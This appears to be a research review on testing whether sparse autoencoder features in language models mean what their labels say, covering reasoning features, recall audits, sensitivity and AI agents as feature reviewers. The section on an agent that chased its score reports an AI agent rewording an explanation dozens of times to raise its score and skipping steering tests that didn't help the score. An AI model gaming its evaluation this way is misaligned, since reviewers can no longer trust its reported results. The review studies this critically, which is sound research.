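Feature 4010 comes from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and the researchers selected it using the general questions. Its top examples are the openings of solutions, where the model writes that it needs to consider how many marbles Olivia has or identify the operation for sharing nine cookies among three friends. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the feature represents planning how to solve a problem.

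Token injection didn't contradict this. None of the eight methods had a significant effect of 0.2 or more, so the feature counted as context-dependent.

Gemini then proposed that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to", and wrote ordinary texts that begin with it, such as one about wiping crumbs off a table and another about putting on a heavy coat. According to Gemini's summary, the feature's activation was about 677 both on such texts and on real problem solving. Gemini also rewrote the cookie problem without the phrase, as an instruction to divide the 9 cookies by 3 people to get 3 each. The feature was essentially off on this version, although the arithmetic was still there.

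This is good evidence against the planning interpretation, but Gemini's explanation that the feature activates on "I" within the phrase "First, I need to" can't be quite right either. Gemma processes text from left to right, so the feature's activity at "I" cannot depend on "need to", which comes later. The trigger is more likely "First, I", perhaps only near the start of a text. A dependence on position might also explain why token injection missed it, since the program inserted three-token sequences at random positions. A feature can therefore be "context-dependent" in this study and still respond to little more than a fixed phrase.

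Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. For feature 14872, one supposedly non-reasoning text describes someone assembling a bookshelf who looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom. Many people would call that reasoning. For feature 491, Gemini rewrote a plan for answering a question about AI ethics as a plain statement that the risks are greatest during data collection. This removed the planning, so a feature for planning should be inactive on the new version.

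### What the negative result rules out

The activation thresholds in the second test are objective, but the test is weak where it relies on Gemini to determine whether a text contains reasoning and whether a paraphrase preserves it. The paper describes no human check of these classifications.

The test is also very strict. Gemini can write up to 50 texts of each kind, and three successes of each kind are enough to count against the feature. It's unclear whether any feature could pass. Researchers could check this by running the same procedure on a feature they already understand well, with criteria adapted to its concept. Without that check, the result of zero out of 248 could partly reflect how hard the test is.

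The selection probably favoured cues as well, because mathematics solutions differ from general web text in many ways besides reasoning. A 64-token text also leaves little room for the model to backtrack or check an earlier step. If the researchers kept the beginning of each solution, as the paper's appendix suggests, that would help explain why so many features respond to openings such as "First, I need to".

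Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't rule out two further possibilities. A feature might respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or the model might spread its reasoning over many features, none of which would pass the tests alone. They also say that cues and reasoning are not opposites. Banning ten cue words made DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B much worse at mathematics, so a feature that tracks such words may well matter to the model's performance.

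The study doesn't directly retest the 46 features that passed the ReasonScore review. It used the same SAE but selected features by Cohen's *d*, and it doesn't say how many of the 46 were among its candidates. The two scores may often give different results. In the same layer, *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* found that the difference between reasoning and other text was more closely related to its own measure of abstractness than to ReasonScore. Still, ReasonScore is designed to favor features that are active near ten particular words, so many of the 46 would probably respond to token injection. Researchers should run that test before calling them reasoning features.

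The study shows that a high association score is weak evidence that a feature tracks reasoning, even when the feature's examples look sensible.

### Two steering studies

Both groups also steered with their features, at twice the feature's maximum activation, but their results look very different:

| | Galichin and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
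| Features reported | Seven, mostly chosen for their results on MATH-500 | The top three by Cohen's *d* |
| Change on AIME 2024, in points | +3.4 to +13.4 | −16.7 to 0 |
| Change on GPQA Diamond, in points | −3.5 to +4.0 | −24.3 to −4.6 |
| Comparison with random features | None described | None described |

Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal in their abstract, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA Diamond. The questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. A score far below that suggests that steering often stopped the model from giving a usable answer. Galichin and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 8 times the maximum on their own model before choosing 2, whereas Ma and colleagues tested only 2, on a different model. Ma and colleagues' result may therefore mean only that the steering was too strong.

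The studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and chose their features differently. Neither establishes what the features represent. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and so change what it writes next, even if the feature contains no information about the reasoning.

### An order for further tests

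After the review, a team can run five tests on the accepted features, starting with the simplest test. The examples below assume that reviewers accepted a feature for flattery.

**1. New texts.** The team collects or writes flattering replies that weren't used in the scoring or the dashboards, and checks whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* reports a feature that Neuronpedia's explanation linked to web development instructions. Texts written from that explanation didn't activate the feature, because it responds to code in the programming language Dart. *SAGE* (2025) describes a feature with the explanation "English negative contractions using 'n't'" that responded only to "can't", and not to "won't" or "don't". Passing this test is evidence that the description holds beyond the examples it was based on.

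**2. Near misses.** Near misses are texts that resemble flattery but aren't, such as deserved praise, a film review that calls the film amazing, or a news story about a flatterer. As with explanation scores, the team can look for texts that activate a similar feature but not this one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses such texts and has two language models test each other's explanations, so neither judges its own. If the feature stays inactive on near misses, the team can claim that the feature distinguishes flattery from related things.

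**3. Paraphrases.** Someone rewrites flattering replies in different words, and a person confirms that they are still flattering. If the feature stays active on the rewritten replies, that supports the claim that it doesn't depend on particular words. Any rewrite changes many features at once, so the team should measure other features too. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a language model to rewrite texts to change particular features. Before any filtering, the targeted features shifted by 0.31 to 0.55 on a normalised scale, and other features shifted by 0.12 to 0.23.

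**4. Token insertion.** The team inserts the feature's top tokens into neutral replies, and random tokens into other copies for comparison. Ma and colleagues compared only with unaltered text, so part of the effect they measured could come from disrupting the text. If the feature stays inactive, the team can claim that those tokens alone aren't enough to activate it. Feature 4010 shows why the team should also try longer phrases and put them at the start of the text.

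**5. Steering against random features.** The team amplifies the feature and checks whether replies become more flattering, then repeats the test with random features at matched strength. It needs many random features because random selections vary, as Liu and colleagues found in 32 draws. In the multiple-choice audit by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, even carefully selected features had little more effect than random ones. A clear difference between the team's feature and the random ones supports the claim that the feature can control flattery.

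Whether a feature controls the model's behavior is a separate question from what the feature means. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects features that make keywords for a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranks them by how well they control the model. Steering with these features moved models from wrong lines of reasoning to right ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, although the first selection step uses only keywords. A feature's effect can also differ from what its dashboard suggests. Galichin and colleagues interpreted feature 61104, the one with the largest AIME gain, as uncertainty, but GPT-4o described the effect of steering with it on the text as added conceptual depth, such as analogies and trade-offs.

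For the first four tests, the team should decide in advance how many texts to use and report the share that the feature gets right, because with enough attempts someone will find three counterexamples to almost any feature. A feature that fails a test can still be useful under a narrower description. For instance, feature 4010 detects planning poorly but seems to be good at detecting a certain way of opening an answer.

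These tests add little work. Ma and colleagues took about an hour on one graphics processor to select 100 features and run token injection on them, and about two hours to test up to 20 features with Gemini's counterexamples. At that rate, running both tests on all 46 ReasonScore features would take less than a day.

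## Checking the features that the ranking left out

Reviewing and testing a shortlist measures its precision but not its recall, which also depends on how many of the right features the score ranked too low. To estimate that number, a team has to review some of the features that the ranking left out.

### Estimating recall from a random sample

In the ReasonScore review, Galichin and colleagues accepted 46 of 200 shortlisted features, which left 65,336 others in the dictionary. Suppose a team with the same numbers draws 300 of those others at random, and its reviewers accept three of them by the same criteria. The estimated number of missed features is

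$$\hat M = N\,\frac{x}{n} = 65{,}336 \times \frac{3}{300} \approx 650$$

where *N* is the number of rejected features, *n* is the number sampled and *x* is the number accepted. Recall is then about 46/(46 + 650), or 7%.

This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only three features. The 95% interval for the share of right features among the rejected ones is 0.21% to 2.89%, or about 135 to 1,890 missed features, so recall could be anywhere from 2% to 25%. The score may still be good, since reviewers accepted 23% of the shortlist and only 1% of the rest. But the rest is over 300 times as large as the shortlist, so even a low rate adds up to many features, as in the base-rate calculation.

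If the reviewers accept none of the 300, the team can't conclude that nothing is missing. When a share *p* of the rejected features are right, the probability of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, or roughly 3/*n* for a sample of *n* features. The team could therefore say with 95% confidence that it missed no more than about 650 features. If the reviewers had accepted three of the 300, 650 would be the best estimate of the number missed. To show that recall is at least 50%, the team would have to review about 4,000 rejected features without accepting one, which would take 200 hours at three minutes each.

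Reviewers' mistakes matter more here than on the shortlist, because each accepted feature stands for about 218 others. If reviewers wrongly accept 0.5% of the features they see, on average half of the three accepted features are mistakes, and the estimate drops to about 330. If they wrongly accept 1%, mistakes alone would be expected to produce all three, so the audit is no evidence that anything is missing. In the worked example of a blinded review, reviewers wrongly accepted about 8% of the controls. A team should therefore put the features accepted in the audit through the further tests, such as near misses and paraphrases. It should also put the 46 from the shortlist through them, so that both halves of the recall calculation follow the same standard.

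Control features can also serve as the audit sample if the team drew them at random from all features outside the shortlist. Controls matched to the shortlist for activation frequency are not a random sample, so the team would have to weight them before using them in the audit.

### Sampling more heavily below the cut-off

If the score works at all, right features should be more common just below the cut-off than at the bottom of the ranking. A team can take advantage of this by dividing the rejected features into bands and sampling each band at a different rate. The estimate is then a sum over bands, and its standard error follows from the shares *p*ₕ of right features in each:

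$$\hat M = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{x_h}{n_h}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h N_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

For a fixed number of reviews, the error is smallest when *n*ₕ is proportional to *N*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). The table applies this rule to invented shares that give a total of 300 missed features.

| Rank | Features | Share that are right | Reviews in a random sample | Reviews in the best split |
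|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 to 1,200 | 1,000 | 12% | 5 | 34 |
| 1,201 to 5,200 | 4,000 | 3% | 18 | 70 |
| Below 5,200 | 60,336 | 0.1% | 277 | 196 |

With 300 reviews, the standard error is about 255 features for a random sample and 168 for the best split. A random sample would need nearly 700 reviews to match the best split's standard error.

The team can easily oversample the top band. The best split samples the top band at about ten times the rate of the bottom one, but two thirds of the reviews still go to the bottom band because most of the features are there. If the team used 250 reviews on the top band and 25 on each of the others, the standard error would rise to about 406, which is worse than ignoring the bands. Each right feature found in the bottom band would then represent over 2,400 features in the estimate. The team won't know the share of right features in each band in advance,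 but it can estimate the shares roughly from a small first sample of each band.

Sampling heavily near the cut-off makes more sense when the team only wants to know whether to lower it. In this example, reviewers who continued down the ranking would find a right feature every 25 minutes in the first band, every 100 minutes in the second, and every 50 hours in the last.

### Sensitivity

An audit estimates how many features are missing but not why they scored low. A feature can score low because its explanation score is wrong. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) found such cases while measuring sensitivity, which explanation scores mostly don't measure.

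A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it activates on texts similar to the ones that are known to activate it. Detection and fuzzing take their activating texts from those on which the feature was active, so they can't show where it should have been active but wasn't. Tian and colleagues measured this as follows:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens and collect 15 short extracts that activate the feature. Ten have the strongest activations, and the other five come from a sample that favours stronger ones.
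2. Show the extracts to GPT-4.1-mini, with the active tokens marked, and ask for new texts that share their common traits and vary in the same ways.
3. Run the model on ten of the new texts. The sensitivity is the share that activate the feature.

For a feature that activates on "resource" in programming texts, one extract is a question about the Java equivalent of JavaScript's resource folder, and a new text is a question about configuring the resource directory in a Python web application. The researchers didn't give the language model an explanation of the feature. When they included one in early trials, fewer of the new texts activated the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general.

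Tian and colleagues applied the method to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they could test scored well, and sensitivity correlated only weakly with the explanation score (0.24). Some features had a sensitivity of at least 0.8 but an explanation score of 0.6 or less. They examined these features and found most of them understandable, so they attribute the mismatch to noise in the automated score. A ranking by explanation score would have put these features near the bottom, which is the kind of mistake an audit should find. The evidence is informal, since they show only eight randomly chosen examples and describe no blinded rating of them.

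Conversely, a feature can rank near the top by explanation score but fail to activate on much of what it seems to represent. Of 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, but chance can't explain most of these low sensitivities. A feature that really activates on 90% of such texts would score 0.5 or less only about once in 600 tests.

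Eight of the 1,347 features activated on none of their ten texts. For three of these, the test may be at fault, because the new texts began with the words that were supposed to activate the feature. The other five look like features that would pass a dashboard review but be useless as detectors.

Tian and colleagues also checked whether the new texts that failed to activate a feature were similar enough to the extracts that did. People compared individual texts with the feature's activating extracts, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the extracts, compared with 83% of real activating texts, and rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated. This is fairly convincing evidence that the failed texts were similar enough, although the numbers are small and at least one of the researchers was among the raters.

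The method's main limitation is that it can test only some features. A feature must have 15 activating extracts in 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of the shortened extracts must still activate it. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features met both conditions. The features left out include rare ones and those that depend on a long context, which may be the ones someone looking for deception needs.

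Low sensitivity can also help a team find features that it left out because of their rank. Tian and colleagues mention absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive because a more specific one such as "algebra" is active instead. If an accepted flattery feature is inactive on some clearly flattering replies, the team can look up which other features are active on those replies and review them, whatever their rank. Teams will probably need to do this more often with large dictionaries. In the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for dictionaries of a million.

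### Features best described by their effect

Some features score low because the explainer looks for a pattern in the wrong place. In an example OpenAI gave in 2023, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The activating texts would look the same in both cases.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. Neither the activating text nor the effect explains the feature well alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

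The researchers compared the usual method, which writes explanations from activating texts, with two that use the output. The first, VocabProj, finds the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and *W*_U is the matrix that turns the model's activity into a number for each token in its vocabulary. The explainer then explains the feature from the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest. This takes one matrix multiplication and no search through a collection of texts. The second method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 short random texts and lists the tokens whose numbers change most.

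The researchers then tested each explanation in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the explanation passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with each of two random features, producing three sets of texts. A language model then picked the set that best matched the explanation, so a random guess would be right one third of the time.

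Explanations based on activating texts usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, they passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Combining the methods generally worked best on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy, and each of the three methods failed it more than 40% of the time. But a ranking that uses only activating texts puts features known mainly by their effects at a disadvantage.

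The team also compared by hand the explanations from activating texts and from VocabProj, for 100 features whose explanations had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two were similar. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the VocabProj explanation was a more general form of the one from activating texts. In the remaining 13% the two had no clear connection.

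An earlier test of the GPT-2 XL explanations from Bills and colleagues had a similar result. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated each explanation as two separate claims: that the neuron activates on all texts about a concept and no others, and that it causally affects how the model handles the concept. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts in their explanations.

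Since June 2025, Neuronpedia has offered an explanation method that uses output tokens. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes two extra lists that the explainer now receives: the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the tokens that come immediately after its strongest activations. The older method had explained one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. The promoted tokens were all cities, so the new explanation is "cities". Another feature's explanation changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8" because an 8 followed every one of its strongest activations.

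The second example needs caution because the tokens that the feature promotes had nothing to do with the number 8, so the evidence comes entirely from what follows in the texts. The feature may help the model write an 8, or it may just be active where an 8 is likely. Steering would help show which. Lin also warns that short explanations based on lists of tokens could miss subtle patterns in longer texts, and gives individual examples rather than an overall comparison of scores.

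Output tokens can also help with features that never entered the ranking. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that were classed as dead in Neuronpedia's data and used their output tokens to build texts that might activate them. This worked for 62% of those from the residual stream, the running state that passes from layer to layer, but only 9% of those from the MLP layers, which contain the neurons. Most of the successes came from an input of just two tokens, a start-of-text marker and one word. Such inputs show that a feature can activate, but they give little evidence that it does anything important in ordinary text. Still, they take little effort to try, so a team searching for a rare behaviour has reason to check the dead features before discarding them.

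### GPT-2 XL, three years later

A score and a later review can diverge widely, as they did for GPT-2 XL, the model whose neurons OpenAI's 2023 pipeline explained. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that most neurons are much easier to understand than the field had believed. Cammarata had worked on the 2023 project, and Bills and colleagues credit him with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that the 2023 work interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons, while he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

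The 1.7% depends on the score cut-off. It corresponds to about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons, but OpenAI announced that over 1,000, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. The 1.7% must therefore come from a lower cut-off, and a somewhat different cut-off would have changed it severalfold.

Cammarata's essay gives a third figure, 90%, for a newer and much larger model. The three figures measure different things:

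| | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What counts as one unit | A neuron | A neuron | A neuron's positive or negative side |
| Criterion | GPT-4's explanation predicts the activations well enough | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Basis | Automated scores for every neuron | Judgment on a random 500, with AI tools | Preliminary audits |

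A neuron could fail the first criterion but pass the second if GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation in 2023, or if the neuron's one meaning was too subtle to express in a short phrase. The 70% has a sampling error of only about 4 percentage points either way, so sampling error is not the issue.

The 90% is also generous because the audits judged each Qwen3-32B neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two successes. If the two poles were independent, both would be clean in only about 81% of neurons, and some of those neurons would still have two meanings. The essay reports that another 7% of poles do two related jobs and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the essay at length, also cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly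 comparable.

Even so, the second figure can serve as a check on the first. If 70% of all neurons have one main meaning, then a shortlist of 1.7% of them had a recall of at most 2.4% by that standard. Recall would be higher by a stricter standard.

Cammarata's examples suggest that reviewers often stopped looking too early. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers took it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V shape, because it also responds to foxes' faces but not to a snail's shell. A neuron in a language model was active mostly on "pr", but also on strings of encoded characters and some Bengali text. These also contained "pr" words once they were decoded or translated.

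A determined reviewer can find a shared meaning in almost any set of examples, so these reinterpretations need controls. One control would be to mix the top examples of two unrelated neurons and measure how often the same reviewer, with the same tools, finds "one main meaning" in the mixture. If that happened 30% of the time, a 70% rate for single neurons would be much less impressive.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has a similar concern. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. He called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He also doubts anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. The Hindustan Times gives the example of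 a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. This objection applies equally to SAE features, and reviewing one dashboard at a time cannot answer it.

Another finding supports a return to neurons without depending on Cammarata's judgments. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, and used the neurons to trace how a model computes its answers.

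Neurons are a sensible second place to look when a team checks its recall. A random sample of rejected SAE features can reveal only what is in the SAE's dictionary, which leaves out part of the model's activity. The team can compute the same association score for neurons without extra training and review the highest-ranked ones alongside the audit sample.

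## Using language models as reviewers

A shortlist of 200 features, 200 controls and an audit sample of 300 rejected features make 700 dashboards, which would take each reviewer 35 hours at three minutes per dashboard. Language models already write and score explanations, so a team might also use them to review dashboards. Recent studies suggest that they are useful for writing test texts and running experiments, but less reliable at interpreting the results. A team can find out how far to trust a model only by having people judge the same dashboards without seeing the model's judgments, then comparing the two.

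### Nineteen failures in fifty explanations

Parkhamchuk and Payne manually checked the explanations that Delphi, the standard pipeline, produced for the first 50 features of a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They wanted each explanation to cover most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two short sentences, hold up in edge cases, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed.

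| Problem | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Lists of tokens that missed a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Missed an effect on the output | 7 | Described the input of a feature that anticipates words about applications |
| False | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear | 3 | 89 words about days and times for a feature that responds to times in event announcements |

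They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and gave it the tools a researcher would use on Neuronpedia. It could sample weak activations, write sentences to test a hypothesis, steer the feature, score its explanation and try again. This worked well in some cases. The agent wrote sentences about music videos and found that one feature responds to recorded evidence, not to the word "video" in general. Delphi had attributed another feature to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly attributed it to nouns related to television.

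For 27 features, Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked experts in interpretability to write explanations, using prompt tests and steering. These are the average scores:

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

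The embedding score uses a model that turns texts into lists of numbers. It measures whether the model places the explanation closer to texts that activate the feature than to other texts. Delphi and the agent each had the best average on 13 features, and the experts had the best average on one.

The study's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are overall averages. The experts were behind Delphi by 27 points on detection, 16 on the overall average and less than 2 on the embedding score. They came last on every measure, but nearly all of the gap comes from the two tests in which a language model has to apply the explanation.

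### Why careful explanations scored worse

One of the 27 features responds to "so far". Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' explanation, which also included the feature's activation on "thus" in "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

The longer explanation was probably correct, and scored only 59% because the scorer misapplied it. Taken literally, it should do about as well as the short one or better. Every text with "so far" fits both, so the longer one can do worse only on inactive texts that contain "thus far" or "to date", which must be rare. If half of the test texts activated the feature and the scorer was right about all the inactive ones, it must have judged that only 18% of the activating texts fit the longer explanation, because ½ × (0.18 + 1) = 0.59. But nearly all of the activating texts must have contained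 "so far", and therefore fit the longer explanation, because the short one scored 97.5%.

Another of the experts' explanations, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although people found it accurate when they tested it by hand. A feature without any clear pattern could lower a score to the chance level of 50%, but it probably wouldn't lower it this far, so the scorer seems to have got many answers backwards.

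For the feature that predicts words about applications, the problem is the test. The experts described what the feature predicts and scored 55%, while Delphi described the texts that activate it and scored 85.5%. Detection measures only how well a description predicts activation, so the experts could not score higher for finding the feature's effect.

These cases support the view that the scorer penalises careful explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne also see weak evidence that many SAE features have no clean meaning. The best of the three explanations scored 91.6% on average for features with at least half their activation on a single token, but 76.7% for features with less than a tenth. The experts had also looked at weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total and are much noisier than the top examples. An honest explanation of such a feature needs qualifications, and no short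 phrase will predict its activations well.

Messy features can explain why all three methods sometimes score badly, but not why the experts scored lower than the other two. The gap between the experts and the agent was widest on the five features dominated by one token, even though these should be the cleanest. The experts averaged 70.0% on them and the agent 91.6%. Both views are probably partly right, but the scorer's poor handling of qualifications probably explains more of the experts' shortfall.

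The comparison still doesn't prove that the experts' explanations were better. The experts wrote them to satisfy Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria, and the study describes no independent test of their quality. A fairer test would measure how well people can use each explanation to predict which new texts activate the feature. If the experts' explanations did better with human readers but worse with Haiku, the problem would be the scorer.

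### An agent that chased its score

The agent could score its explanation without limit. On the feature for nonstandard grammar, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then reworded its explanation 45 times without further experiments, for a 2% improvement. Suppose rewording changes a score at random, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of 45 equally good wordings would then score about 2.2 points above the average, so luck could account for the whole gain.

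The score also affected what the agent investigated. The agent rarely used its steering tool, which was meant for features with a strong effect on the output, because steering results don't raise a detection or fuzzing score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the explanation with the highest score beat both the agent and Delphi. Haiku wrote and scored all the automatic explanations, so its preferences in wording could have influenced both steps.

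Other researchers report more success with agents. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that tests competing hypotheses with several measures and improves on explanations written in one attempt. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, 2026) suggests that some features have seemed uninterpretable only because earlier studies gave the explainer a single attempt. If so, some of Parkhamchuk and Payne's difficult features may have a meaning that their agent missed.

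Using the same score to search for explanations and to judge them can inflate the result, much like tuning a cut-off on the data used to report its precision. Testing on held-out texts only partly fixes this. It removes gains that depend on chance patterns in the original texts, but if the scorer always mishandles long explanations, an agent that learns to write short ones will score well on new texts too. The final check therefore needs a different kind of test, and preferably a different judge. For example, a team could let an agent search using detection scores, then have people predict activations from the explanations it chooses.

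### Can agents choose the right feature?

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents find a feature for a given concept, such as Portuguese or clinical symptom reports. The agent must choose one of 131,072 features from a layer of Gemma 2 9B. It writes up to 64 texts per request, and a program returns either the most active features or the activations of candidates the agent names. Ten agents each attempted 20 tasks three times.

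Tan and colleagues compared each choice with a reference feature, which they call the "Expert", using three scores:

$$\text{Rank} = 100\,\frac{2r_E}{r_f+r_E}, \qquad \text{Activation} = 100\max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC}-1)$$

$$\text{Steering} = 100\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{T_f-\max(T_0,T_R)}{4}\right)$$

Here *r*_f and *r*_E are the average positions of the agent's feature and the reference feature when all features are ranked by activation on texts about the concept. The AUROC measures how well the agent's feature separates these texts from near misses and unrelated ones. *T* is a rating from 0 to 4 of how strongly the model's output expresses the concept, with the feature amplified (*f*), without steering (0) or with a random direction (*R*).

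| Score | Reference features | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Activation | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

The agents searched in different ways. On average, Claude Opus 5 tested 80 candidates per task with 78 texts, GPT-5.6 Sol tested 20 with 115, and Kimi K3 tested 32 with 39. Kimi K3 had the best average score, so more searching did not guarantee a better choice.

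Some of the tests were very good. While looking for a cat feature, Opus 5 found a candidate with an activation of 33 on a sentence about a cat. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which gave activations of 44 and 25, and rejected the candidate because it was responding to the letters "cat".

In other runs, an agent designed a good test and then misread the result. To find a feature for Portuguese, Opus 5 compared a Portuguese passage with its Spanish and English translations. It then submitted a feature that had a higher activation on the English (4.5) than on the Portuguese (3.8). GLM-5.2 tested its feature for clinical symptoms on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms. The activation was 70, which the agent described as negligible.

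The agents' choices also varied between runs. Depending on the agent, all three runs ended with the same feature on only 20% to 55% of tasks. Opus 5 chose the reference feature in 25 of its 60 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 24 of its 60, but they missed it for different reasons. Opus 5 tested the reference feature and then chose another in 27 runs. Sonnet 5 did that in nine runs, and in 21 others it never tested the reference feature, although the feature appeared in its search results.

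The gap between the agents and the reference features does not measure how agents compare with people doing the same task. For most concepts, Tan and colleagues checked the reference feature on the same texts they later used for evaluation, which favours that feature. The agents also had no steering tool, so they had to choose features for steering from activations alone. GPT-4o rated the steered texts, and the paper reports no human check of its ratings.

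A low score doesn't always mean a bad choice either. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference feature (88.75 compared with 85.00). The feature scored only 4 out of 100 for Rank because its average position was 643rd, while the reference feature's was 13th.

### An agent checked by two reviewers

Liu and colleagues found that most features differ in meaning between input and output. They used an agent called DAFI to describe what activates each feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are connected. The program scores each part separately, and the agent revises whichever part fails, for up to ten rounds. Of 250 features, 20 (8%) passed all three parts at the first attempt and 200 (80%) after revision.

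The overall pass rate of 80% depends on the cut-offs. A description of the connection needs 4 points out of 5 to pass, and requiring 5 would lower the overall pass rate to 16%. Raising the limits for the input description from 0.8 to 0.9 instead would lower it to 50%.

Liu and colleagues also had to redesign one score because it was easy to game. Their first output score measured how many of the promoted tokens a description covered, so a vague description could cover them all. The current version subtracts a penalty for suppressed tokens that the description also covers:

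$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{promotion covered} - \text{suppression covered}}{\text{total promotion}}$$

Suppose a feature raises the scores of "cute" and "lovely" by 3 and 2 and lowers the score of "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers the first two words and gets 5/5 = 1. The description "words for describing animals" covers all three and gets (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged the descriptions, so a human check was essential. In a blinded review, two of the study's authors assessed 40 features. The program's verdict on whether the connection was plausible matched one reviewer's on 38 features (95.0%) and the other's on 37 (92.5%). This is good evidence that the verdict is reliable, although the sample was small and the reviewers had helped develop the method. The comparison doesn't cover the output score.

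A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the final descriptions using the same evidence and rules. It agreed with DeepSeek on 87.1% of verdicts about outputs and 80.4% of those about connections. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the 200 successes would also pass with the second judge. The number could well be lower than 200, because the agent had revised its work to pass DeepSeek's review.

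DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per feature. At that rate, a shortlist of 200 features would take about 150 million tokens and a dictionary of 16,384 features about 12 billion, so it makes more sense to run this kind of agent after the ranking than before it.

### Agreement with people and between models

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* compared models and people on a task that doesn't depend on how an explanation is worded. The judge sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The authors did the task themselves for 105 features and were right 64% of the time on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on individual features correlated with theirs at 0.83.

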